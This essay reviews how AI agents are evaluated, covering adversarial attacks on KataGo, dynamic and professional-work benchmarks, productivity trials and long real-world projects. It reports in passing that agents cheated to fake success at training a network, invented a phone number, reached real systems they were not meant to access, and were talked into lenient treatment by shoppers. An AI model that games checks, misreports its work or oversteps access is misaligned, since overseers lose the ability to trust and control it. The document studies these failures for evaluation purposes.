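KataGo was strong against ordinary opponents, whose games rarely led to the positions in which it was weak. If such a position came up in one game in 10,000, a test of 1,000 games would have about a 90% chance of missing it. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can steer every game towards it. A success rate measured on a random sample of situations therefore predicts performance only when nobody is choosing the situations.

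KataGo's developers then added examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested two of the improved versions. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developers added positions from the new attacks, another retrained attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, which was also searching much more deeply. The attackers won less often than they had against the original program, so the training probably helped, but KataGo still misplayed positions that people can easily play correctly.

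The repair failed partly because the defenders trained on known attacks, and the attackers could then look for new ones. The same could happen with a shop agent that learns to refuse a fake company rule. A low failure rate on known tricks is weak evidence that the agent will resist a new one that a customer invents.

### Tests with changes built in

Some benchmarks now change the environment during a task but still score the agent automatically. *Gaia2* (2026), from Meta, uses a simulated set of consumer apps in which events happen whether or not the agent acts. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform, lists 1,120 scenarios. An agent may have to act at a set time, respond to a message that arrives partway through the task, or deal with another agent that has replaced an app such as email or shopping. A slow agent can therefore fail a task it could have completed with more time, whereas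 a static test doesn't penalise slowness.

*CostBench* (2025) tests whether an agent can find the cheapest sequence of tools and adjust its plan when conditions change. During a task, a tool may become unavailable because of what the agent did earlier, or the prices of all the tools may change. These disruptions are optional, so a tester can run the same task from the same starting conditions with and without them, and measure how much they lower the agent's score.

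To make comparisons fair, CostBench schedules disruptions according to the estimated length of the best plan, so that every agent following that plan meets the same ones. Its designers therefore have to know the best plan. Gaia2 checks each action that changes something in the simulated world, which also makes it suitable for training by reinforcement learning. Developers can practise on both kinds of disruption, as they did with coding tests. Both benchmarks are dynamic but not open-ended, because their designers chose the possible events in advance. Neither exposes agents to real people with their own goals, such as the 70 journalists who tried to get a free PlayStation.

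### Which failures belong to the model?

When a person and a model fail together, replacing only one of them can show the cause. *MedRoundsQA* did this by having resident physicians and language models question the same simulated patient in 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns per case. The physicians identified the condition in 48% of cases and needed about seven turns on average. The models averaged 27% and needed about 12 turns. The patient was the same, so the models' lower score came from how they asked questions and interpreted the answers. The physicians also failed more than half the time, which suggests that the cases themselves, or having to diagnose a simulated patient by text, made the task difficult for anyone.

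Real patients introduce errors that better questioning could only partly prevent. They also may not notice when a model is wrong. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between the medical answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three similarly and favourably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The sample is very small, but it shows how a model could become more accurate without its users making better decisions.

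When a request arrives in pieces, failures come mostly from the model, because the simulated user supplies all the facts. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) argue in *Found in Conversation* that the cause is the model's behaviour rather than its ability, since the same model succeeds when it gets the information at once. They trained five small models to wait or ask for missing details, then answer at the end of the conversation as they would have answered the complete request. This closed 75% to 100% of the gap in maths between piecemeal and complete requests. With a little further training, the models also recovered most of the loss on database queries and software commands.

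If the same method works on larger models, developers could close this part of the gap fairly quickly, and benchmark scores would better predict how well models do in conversation. But Chen and colleagues tested their models with the same cooperative kind of simulated user, whereas a patient may leave out a symptom that seems unimportant unless the model asks about it.

The interface mattered a lot in the shops. Anthropic found that one of its most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Adding an AI manager helped much less. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic notes that the manager used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

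Anthropic suspects that many of the agent's bad decisions came from training models to be helpful, which made it act more like a friend than a shopkeeper. A later model may resist pressure better, but a company can reduce some risks without waiting for one. Anthropic also gave the agent a tool for collecting payment before ordering an item, which makes unpaid orders less likely whichever model is used.

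## Tests built from paid work, and trials with people at work

A trial in a real shop tests an agent in only one business, and no one can repeat it under the same conditions. Several groups have instead built benchmarks from work that professionals have already done or would normally be paid to do. Evaluators can repeat these tasks, and the briefs, files and standards resemble those of real jobs. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, experts who design tasks from scratch can specify the requirements most precisely, but tasks based on a professional's workspace reproduce more of what happens when someone delegates a job.

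These benchmarks measure whether an agent's work meets a standard, not whether AI makes people faster or helps a company release more software, so researchers also study people at work.

### Single documents and whole projects

Each task in OpenAI's GDPval requires a single piece of work. The tasks described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) come from 44 occupations, are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and take an expert about seven hours on average. In one example, from the blog post *GDPVAL* (2025), the model acts as an auditor. It receives a spreadsheet of financial-crime risk measures, calculates how large a sample to check, selects rows that meet certain risk criteria, and returns a new spreadsheet with its workings.

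Professionals then compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch, 47.6%, and by December 2025 the best score was 70.9%.

A score of 70.9% means that graders considered the model's version at least as good as the expert's in 70.9% of comparisons, not that 70.9% of the model's work was correct. Graders also disagree with each other. Under30CEO, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that human experts agreed only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks.

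In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used 240 whole freelance projects from fields including architecture, product design and game development. They obtained the original brief, the input files and the finished work for each. The projects had taken people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and had cost $633 on average.

Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed lists of criteria, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. When the benchmark launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Brand and Burnham (2026) reported in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the top scores were still below 5% in February 2026.

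The evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The low score is still credible, because a few disputed verdicts would make much difference only if agents were failing for many different reasons.

Both tests compare an agent's work with a person's and count a tie as a success, so the scoring rule can't explain most of the gap between 70.9% and less than 5%. The freelance projects are about four times as long on average, and many require video, audio or 3D models. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work shared by many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. The two scores don't separate the effect of length from the effect of the type of work.

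A changing environment can't explain the gap either, because the agents failed on long, varied projects in which nothing changed during the work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required contact with other people or a wait before anyone could judge the result, and they checked that each brief contained enough information to complete the project.

Brand and Burnham expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with practical usefulness. But they don't think high scores would show that AI can do a whole digital job without people, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

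### Requirements scattered across files

Part of office work is finding out what a task requires. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes this work. It has 91 tasks in four projects, each lasting several simulated weeks, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The agent has to search company documents, meeting transcripts, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other, to produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation.

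Pass-or-fail checks test whether the agent followed instructions, found requirements hidden in the files and reached the right conclusions. Separate comparisons between models rate the quality of their analysis and presentation. At launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the overall ranking but met every check on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

Artificial Analysis also worked out how many files an agent must read to pass each check. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of checks that needed only the instructions, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Scattered information seems to make the work harder, although checks that involve more files may also need harder reasoning. Searching can't be these models' only problem, because they failed almost half of the checks that needed only the instructions.

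The projects last for weeks, but the agent starts each task without its own earlier submissions. A mistake in the first week's financial model therefore can't spoil the second week's presentation, though it could in a real project.

GDPx, which SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, gives agents up to eight hours per task in a simulated workplace. SemiAnalysis criticises GDPval for putting every necessary detail in the prompt, because gathering information is a large part of most jobs. In one GDPx finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files.

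TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo* reports 206 tasks across 11 equally weighted fields. A model's score is its average success rate on a single attempt, measured over three attempts per task. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12%, Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

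These differences are too small to support a firm ranking. If the tasks are spread evenly, each field has about 19, and consistently passing one more task raises the overall score by about half a point. Opus 5.5's lead of 1.1 points therefore equals about two tasks.

The ranking also depends on which fields are included. Tamindir reports that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model follows its rules). Without these fields, Astra comes first. A company that wants help with materials science would learn more from the ranking without them, but one that needs cybersecurity work has to count a refusal as a failure.

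The tasks came from 14 companies that sell training data to AI developers. If those companies also sell similar tasks for training, scores could rise because models have practised on them, as happened with coding benchmarks.

### Professional work that a program can grade

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to combine real professional work with automatic grading. Experts submitted projects they had already completed, and engineers turned them into tasks on a virtual computer. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, but about 90% remain private, and the published results come from the roughly 150 public ones.

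Most tasks have a basic requirement the agent must meet to receive any credit. In one manufacturing task, the agent writes the path for a cutting tool and scores zero if the tool would collide with something. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the finished surface matches the intended one. An agent passes a task in full only if it receives the maximum score.

The benchmark can include only work that can be graded automatically. Sun and colleagues would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because a program has nothing definite to check. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game in particular software, because a program can make the same moves in both versions and compare the results. Reproducing a game can take a long time and require skill, but it doesn't involve deciding what the game should be.

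At launch, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of tasks in full. The same setup had completed 82% of tasks in Terminal-Bench. On the tasks that needed only a Linux command line, the closest match to Terminal-Bench, it passed 23.3%. Terminal-Bench would have been a very poor guide to how often this agent could complete command-line work from professional projects.

Sun and colleagues examined the failed runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed about three-quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote their own scripts instead of using the specialised software a professional would use.

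Scores have since risen. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first on the original version of the test, with 38.2%, and Gemini 4 Carbon first on version 1.1, with 45.9%. The change of version may account for much of that difference, because GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, scored 34.2% on the original version and 42.6% on version 1.1.

### Why the scores don't fit on one scale

The headline results range from 2.5% to more than 70%, partly because the tests define success differently.

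| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Best at launch | Later best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 in the public set | Graders rate the work at least as good as an expert's | 47.6% | 70.9% (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | A reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% | Under 5% (February 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | The work passes every check | 3% | Elo rating of 1,811 (version 1.1) |
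| Agents' Last Exam | About 150 public | The work receives full credit | 24.0% | 45.9% (version 1.1) |
| GDPx | 206 | A single attempt passes | 12% | None yet |

The percentage for AA-Briefcase is from Claude Fable 5, which led the overall ranking.

The same work can receive very different scores depending on whether partial success counts. Surge AI tested models on 100 tasks that involve reading professional documents, such as dosage tables and contracts. GPT-5.5 met every criterion on only 25% of tasks, but it met 76.76% of the criteria on average.

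Suppose a model has a 77% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. It would meet all the criteria on 27% of tasks with five criteria, but on only 7% of tasks with ten, even though its work is equally good in both cases. In practice, mistakes tend to occur together, so the drop would be smaller, but all-criteria scores from two tests still aren't comparable unless their lists of criteria are similar.

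Sun and colleagues published both measures for the same runs. These are the results for Codex with GPT-5.5:

| Difficulty | Passed in full | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 0.0% | 11.2% |

The choice of measure can change which agent ranks first. When both used the same model, a simpler harness that Sun and colleagues wrote had a higher average score than Codex at every difficulty level, but fully passed slightly fewer tasks (23.0% against 24.0%).

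A manager who plans to correct the work may care about how much of it is right. If the work will go straight to a client, how often everything is right matters more. Neither measure separates serious errors from trivial ones unless the criteria are weighted suitably. Without such weights, a report with the wrong profit figure could get the same score as one with the wrong font, because each misses one criterion.

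Elo ratings, which come from comparing agents with each other, are different again. If one agent is rated *d* points above another, the formula gives it this chance of winning a comparison:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An agent with a lead of 400 points wins about 10 in 11 comparisons. Both agents might still produce unusable work, because the formula depends only on the difference between their ratings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points in its version of GDPval, so a rating of 1,600 means doing about as well as that model. Mazeika and colleagues instead set the human freelancers at 1,000, so readers can also compare agents with people.

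The newest version of AA-Briefcase also uses an Elo-style rating, which combines the checks with comparisons between models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 1,811 and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1,796. The difference is within the published margins of error, and the ratings don't measure how many tasks either model would complete without a mistake.

### Similar rankings at different levels

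Some of these tests still rank models similarly. The table compares four models' scores on version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam and on GDPx:

| Model | Agents' Last Exam | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36.1% | 5.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.2% | 2.7% |

These four models are in the same order on both tests. Gemini 4 Argon also finished ahead of Muse Wonder on both, according to Snorkel AI and TecnoAndroid. But this is only six models, and they vary a lot in ability, which makes the tests more likely to agree. Gemini 4 Carbon's score is about four times as high on Agents' Last Exam as on GDPx, while GLM's is almost ten times as high, so there is no fixed way to convert one score into the other.

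Models that score higher on Artificial Analysis' general index of model ability also tend to get higher AA-Briefcase ratings. But at launch, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 did better than expected from their general scores, and several Google models did worse.

The harness also affects scores on professional work. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 passed 7.2% of tasks in the Codex harness and 20.5% in the OpenClaw harness. Across well-built systems, however, they found that the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of harness.

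### Experienced developers with AI tools

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools made experienced software developers faster (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

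Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Self-reports of time saved are therefore poor evidence unless someone also measures the time.

The result doesn't show that the models couldn't do the tasks. A developer who uses AI has to write instructions, wait for the answer and check it. If the answer is wrong, the developer may have to start again. Suppose a task takes *T* hours without AI, instructing the model and checking its answer takes *c* hours, and the model succeeds with probability *p*. If the developer discards every failed attempt, the expected time with AI is

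c + (1 − p) · T

AI saves time only if its success rate, *p*, is greater than *c* / *T*, where *c* is the time spent instructing the model and checking its work, and *T* is the time the task takes without AI. For a two-hour task with half an hour of instruction and checking, the model has to succeed more than 25% of the time. On average, the developer would save 18 minutes at a success rate of 40% and lose six minutes at 20%.

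This also helps explain why AI may be less useful to someone who knows a project well. If that person could do the same task in 45 minutes but needed half an hour to instruct and check the model, the model would have to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to save time overall. The formula leaves out the time that partly correct work can save and the harm from errors that the developer misses.

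A benchmark score can stand in for *p* only if the benchmark's tasks and standards match the developer's. In METR's later study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, which shows how easily that substitution can fail. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts could save time and money by letting a model try GDPval tasks first and then reviewing its work. This finding comes from an analysis of benchmark results, so it also depends on how closely those tasks resemble the experts' own work.

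METR tried to update the trial with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reports that developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

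METR considered these estimates unreliable because some developers had declined to take part, and others had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, it saves 25% of the total time. But if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no saving. This bias probably made the tools look less useful than they were, and METR decided to change the trial's design.

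### More code, but fewer extra releases

Speeding up individual tasks doesn't always increase final output by as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

A calculation with illustrative percentages shows how coding and releases could grow so differently. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work needed for a release, and AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and correct problems. The release would then need 77% of the original time, so the same team could produce about 30% more releases. Some of the extra code may also have been less valuable than the code people wrote before.

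Downloads depend on even more things outside the developer's control, such as how strong the competitors are and how many people need what the program does. Flat downloads therefore don't show that the code was bad, just as a trading loss doesn't show that a model reasoned badly. But a company that buys AI tools to gain customers can't use the rise in coding activity to predict how many it will gain.

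### Novices in a laboratory

Written tests of laboratory knowledge leave out the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical procedures. One group could use language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core procedures, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

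These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the data are compatible with a completion rate about ten points lower with the models, or about seven points higher, which would more than double the rate. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit for these novices with these models, but not against a moderate one.

Completing the whole series is also a demanding measure, like meeting every criterion on a written task. A model might help someone complete more of the procedures but not all of them. The group with the models did slightly better on most individual procedures, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

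### What a weak effect can and can't show

Models with good benchmark scores didn't clearly help their users in either METR's first trial or the laboratory trial. Both results are evidence against assuming that a capable model will immediately make its users more successful, but they are much weaker evidence about what a model could do alone. The novices in the laboratory trial had to ask useful questions, understand the answers and carry out the procedures themselves. A failure at any of these steps would have hidden the value of a correct answer.

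Conversely, a model that helps people work faster may be unable to do their job alone. It may be handling the easy parts while they make the difficult decisions and correct its mistakes. A trial of assistance measures the benefit of one division of labour, and that benefit may disappear when the division changes. A company that saw a 20% saving and then removed the people could find that the work was no longer good enough.

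The models in a trial are also often out of date when the results appear. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 but appeared in February 2026. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it would have roughly quadrupled in that time. Newer models might therefore give a different result, but longer time horizons on software tasks don't show how much better those models would be at guiding a novice through practical work.

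A more informative trial would give the same tasks to people alone, people with a model and, where possible, the model alone. The medical-advice trial tested models alone and with people. Researchers could test software developers in a similar way, with maintainers judging all the finished work without knowing who or what had produced it. Physical laboratory work is harder to study this way, because a language model needs a person or a robot to carry out its instructions, and the result would also depend on that person's or robot's skill.

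## Single long projects carried out in the real world

Fixed tests can make agents look less capable than they are. People running a benchmark with hundreds of tasks can spend only a little on each, and nobody is available to help an agent when a website sends a login code to someone's phone. In early 2026, a team of AI agents built a C compiler for about $20,000. A benchmark of 100 projects that size would cost $2 million for every model, so agents could gain the ability to complete such projects without any fixed test showing it.

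Open-world evaluations address this problem by concentrating on one large project. Kapoor and colleagues describe them with five loose criteria:

1. The agent works in a real setting, not a closed test environment.
2. The task would take a person days or weeks.
3. There is only one task, or a small set.
4. People can step in when the agent meets an obstacle.
5. Evaluators rely mainly on a close reading of the agent's logs, not on an average score.

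A project doesn't have to meet all five. The compiler agents, for example, worked in a closed environment.

### What a single run can show

A benchmark average estimates how often an agent succeeds under set conditions, while an open-world evaluation estimates what it can do under good conditions, after people have dealt with problems largely unrelated to the ability being tested. Kapoor and colleagues want to use open-world evaluations as an early warning, because something that takes a large budget and some help today may soon be cheap and common.

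One success is weak evidence about the success rate, because an agent that succeeds on only 5% of attempts could still succeed on its first. A 5% success rate is enough for some purposes. If each attempt to publish a phone app cost $25, a spammer using this agent would pay about $500 per published app. A company that needs its app in the store next week could not rely on it. A single failure is also hard to interpret, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt or with a larger budget.

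Human help makes it harder to tell how much of the work the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to state what help they allow, record every intervention and publish the logs. They also recommend that evaluators do trial runs to find faults in the set-up, report costs and say exactly what they are trying to measure.

The logs of a long project may run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in full. *Transect* (2026) examines a single research run in which agents generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the main agent had delegated to others. Evaluators therefore use models to search the logs, but the models can miss things. In 2026, agents under test acted on real systems they were not meant to reach. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the investigators of one such incident relied on other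 agents to find the harmful actions.

### An app in Apple's store

Kapoor and colleagues run a series of these evaluations called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In the first, they asked an agent to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to test the rest of the process. The agent had to sign the app digitally, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app to Apple's reviewers.

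The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It built an app for breathing exercises and submitted it within 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later. The project cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost about $25. Most of the rest paid for checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

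The agent made two notable errors. It couldn't find login details that the team had already given it, so someone had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which the team noticed only in a later review. The finished app works, except for a sound switch that does nothing.

The agent needed five interventions, but Kapoor and colleagues count only the missing login details as avoidable. The others came from Apple's rules or from faults in the set-up, such as a harness crash. That is a fair way to judge whether the agent can do the work, but a company using it would still need a person available for all five interventions, as well as eight hours of human work to set it up.

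Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the agent never had to interpret a rejection and change the app in response. Although the experiment was in a real setting, it hardly tested how the agent would cope with other people's decisions.

### Compilers and browsers

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can carry out. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch, producing 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions. The work took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

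Carlini mostly set up the conditions in which the agents worked. According to one reader's notes on his post, he had to build the tests, the working environment and the feedback that let the agents work together on one codebase without him. Another reader wrote in a summary that the method works only if the automatic checks are nearly perfect.

The compiler also had limitations that Carlini couldn't fix, and users complained that it failed to compile "hello world", the traditional first program, without extra set-up. Similarly, according to Carlini's post, the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't handle some software. Chris Lattner, who has created several widely used compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code from the Opus 4.6 project. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Lattner was generally impressed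 but thought that automating the coding makes design and stewardship more important.

In January 2026, Wilson Lin of Cursor had hundreds of agents using GPT-5.2 build a web browser from scratch. They ran continuously for a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary use, and users reported that its welcome page froze.

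Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed about the compiler and the browser because neither team had specified what its project was measuring. Both projects were impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for days on a well-defined task, but less impressive as software someone might want to use.

A Cloudflare engineer used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites, on a different foundation. According to the announcement, the project cost $1,100 and the new version covered 94% of the original. Analysts later found security weaknesses and pointed out that the project had depended on existing tests and other software, so it was weak evidence that agents could do the same in other areas of software.

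### Games and group projects

Earlier agents often got stuck. In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, and the model spent nearly 80 hours in one part of the game. Most children can finish the whole game in about 25 hours.

Since April 2025, the organisation AI Digest has run the AI Village, in which several agents have their own computers, share a group chat and work towards assigned goals such as raising money for charity, organising an event or gaining newsletter subscribers. During 2025, agents often made up facts, misjudged how well they were doing or repeated unproductive steps. Some tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. The agents that joined late in the year did noticeably better, so the early failures are a poor guide to how current models perform.

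### Two research papers

More recent agents have failed at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent and asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results as conference submissions. The agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training, and the reviewers knew the questions well from months of work on them.

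One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built to handle. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on it, plus computing time for experiments. They had six days, including a one-day extension. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

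The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults on rented machines without help. The way the agents surveyed earlier research impressed the reviewers, who also thought the agents' first ideas resembled the human teams' initial ideas.

The agents' problems began when early experiments gave disappointing results. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the study of tables, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

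Both agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again with a new approach. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them from NeurIPS.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the study of tables using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent found a dataset with real changes in it, which was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small. It also spent its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

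Twelve specialist collaborators who knew the set-up predicted the outcome before seeing any results. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. This didn't happen, so those nine had misjudged which part of the work would be hard.

### Can the agent check its own progress?

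One possible explanation for these results is that agents succeed at long projects when they can check their own progress, and fail when judging the result is the hard part. The table adds two projects from March 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent speed up the training of a small language model, and Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer.

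| Project | Feedback during the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Tests, and real programs to compile | Builds Linux, with some gaps |
| Faster training | Results of five-minute experiments | Training time cut by 11% in two days |
| iPhone app | Error messages, then Apple's verdict | Published |
| Pokémon Red, 2025 | The game screen | Stuck for nearly 80 hours |
| Neural network as a computer | Whether it computes correctly | Agents failed alone, but one succeeded with human guidance |
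| Two research papers | Reviews by AI models | Rejected |

The compiler fits the explanation well, but compilers and research papers differ in many ways, so a comparison within AI research is more informative. Karpathy's agent made progress on a fixed measure of speed. Kirgis and colleagues cite other projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, including one on training small language models. When the question was open-ended, the agents could still run the experiments but couldn't turn them into a good paper.

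But clear feedback isn't always enough. Anyone can test whether a neural network computes correctly, yet both agents that tried to train one without help failed and then cheated to make it look as if they had succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a study by Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they learned, but didn't improve.

The research agents also got feedback, from an AI reviewer that kept rejecting their papers and identified many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later found. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. When a compiler fails a test, an agent knows which program caused the problem and can rerun the test after each change, but a review that recommends rejection doesn't show which new experiment would make the paper acceptable.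 A narrower explanation therefore fits better: agents do well when they can quickly find out whether their last change helped.

Developers train models on tasks that a program can grade, so agents may succeed on such projects because of this practice rather than the feedback they get while working. Researchers could test this by asking agents to build similar software with and without access to the tests. If agents did nearly as well without them, practice would be the more likely reason for their success.

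AI reviews could also be used to train agents. If a model can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could reward agents for papers that the model approves. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A simple check would be to give the AI reviewer the original authors' papers too, and some that experts had rejected.

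Agents with similar results may also differ in how they use feedback. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 long tasks in AI research and development. They found that models with similar final scores had run into different problems, and that reusing earlier experience sometimes helped the models and sometimes misled them. A harness improvement that fixes one agent's weakness might therefore do nothing for another agent with the same score.

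### Small samples and missing comparisons

Critics can object that each of these projects is a sample of one. One success is enough to show that building the compiler was possible, but no number of failed papers can prove that success is impossible. Kirgis and colleagues made five runs, including pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, and all five had similar problems. Even if the runs were independent, an agent with a 45% chance of success would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. The detailed record of what went wrong is better evidence than the count, especially since two different models made several of the same mistakes.

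Selective publication is a more serious problem for the successes. Suppose ten teams each try an ambitious project that has a 10% chance of working. There is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and readers may never hear about the others. Companies that sell the models also have a reason to publicise the best results. When OpenAI's Derrick Choi reported that an agent had worked for 25 hours and written 35,000 lines of code for a design tool, he gave little analysis of what the finished tool could do. If teams announced projects before starting them, as some medical researchers do with trials, readers could see which ones went unreported.

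The same concern applies to AI-written papers that have passed peer review. The company Sakana submitted three papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another company, Intology, reported that a main conference had accepted a paper by its system, although people helped prepare the manuscript. These results suggest that agents can sometimes produce acceptable research. But peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

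Kirgis and colleagues avoided these problems by using the original authors as reviewers, but this introduced others. The reviewers knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are also publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclose this, and they have published the reviews and many of the logs so that others can check their conclusions. The scores were 1 and 2 out of 6, low enough that some bias would not change the verdict.

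A commenter on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own summary, argued that the poor budgeting of time and money might come from the harness rather than the model. The repeat in Codex makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the team put less effort into adapting that harness. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a weak negative result. A fairer test would let them report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

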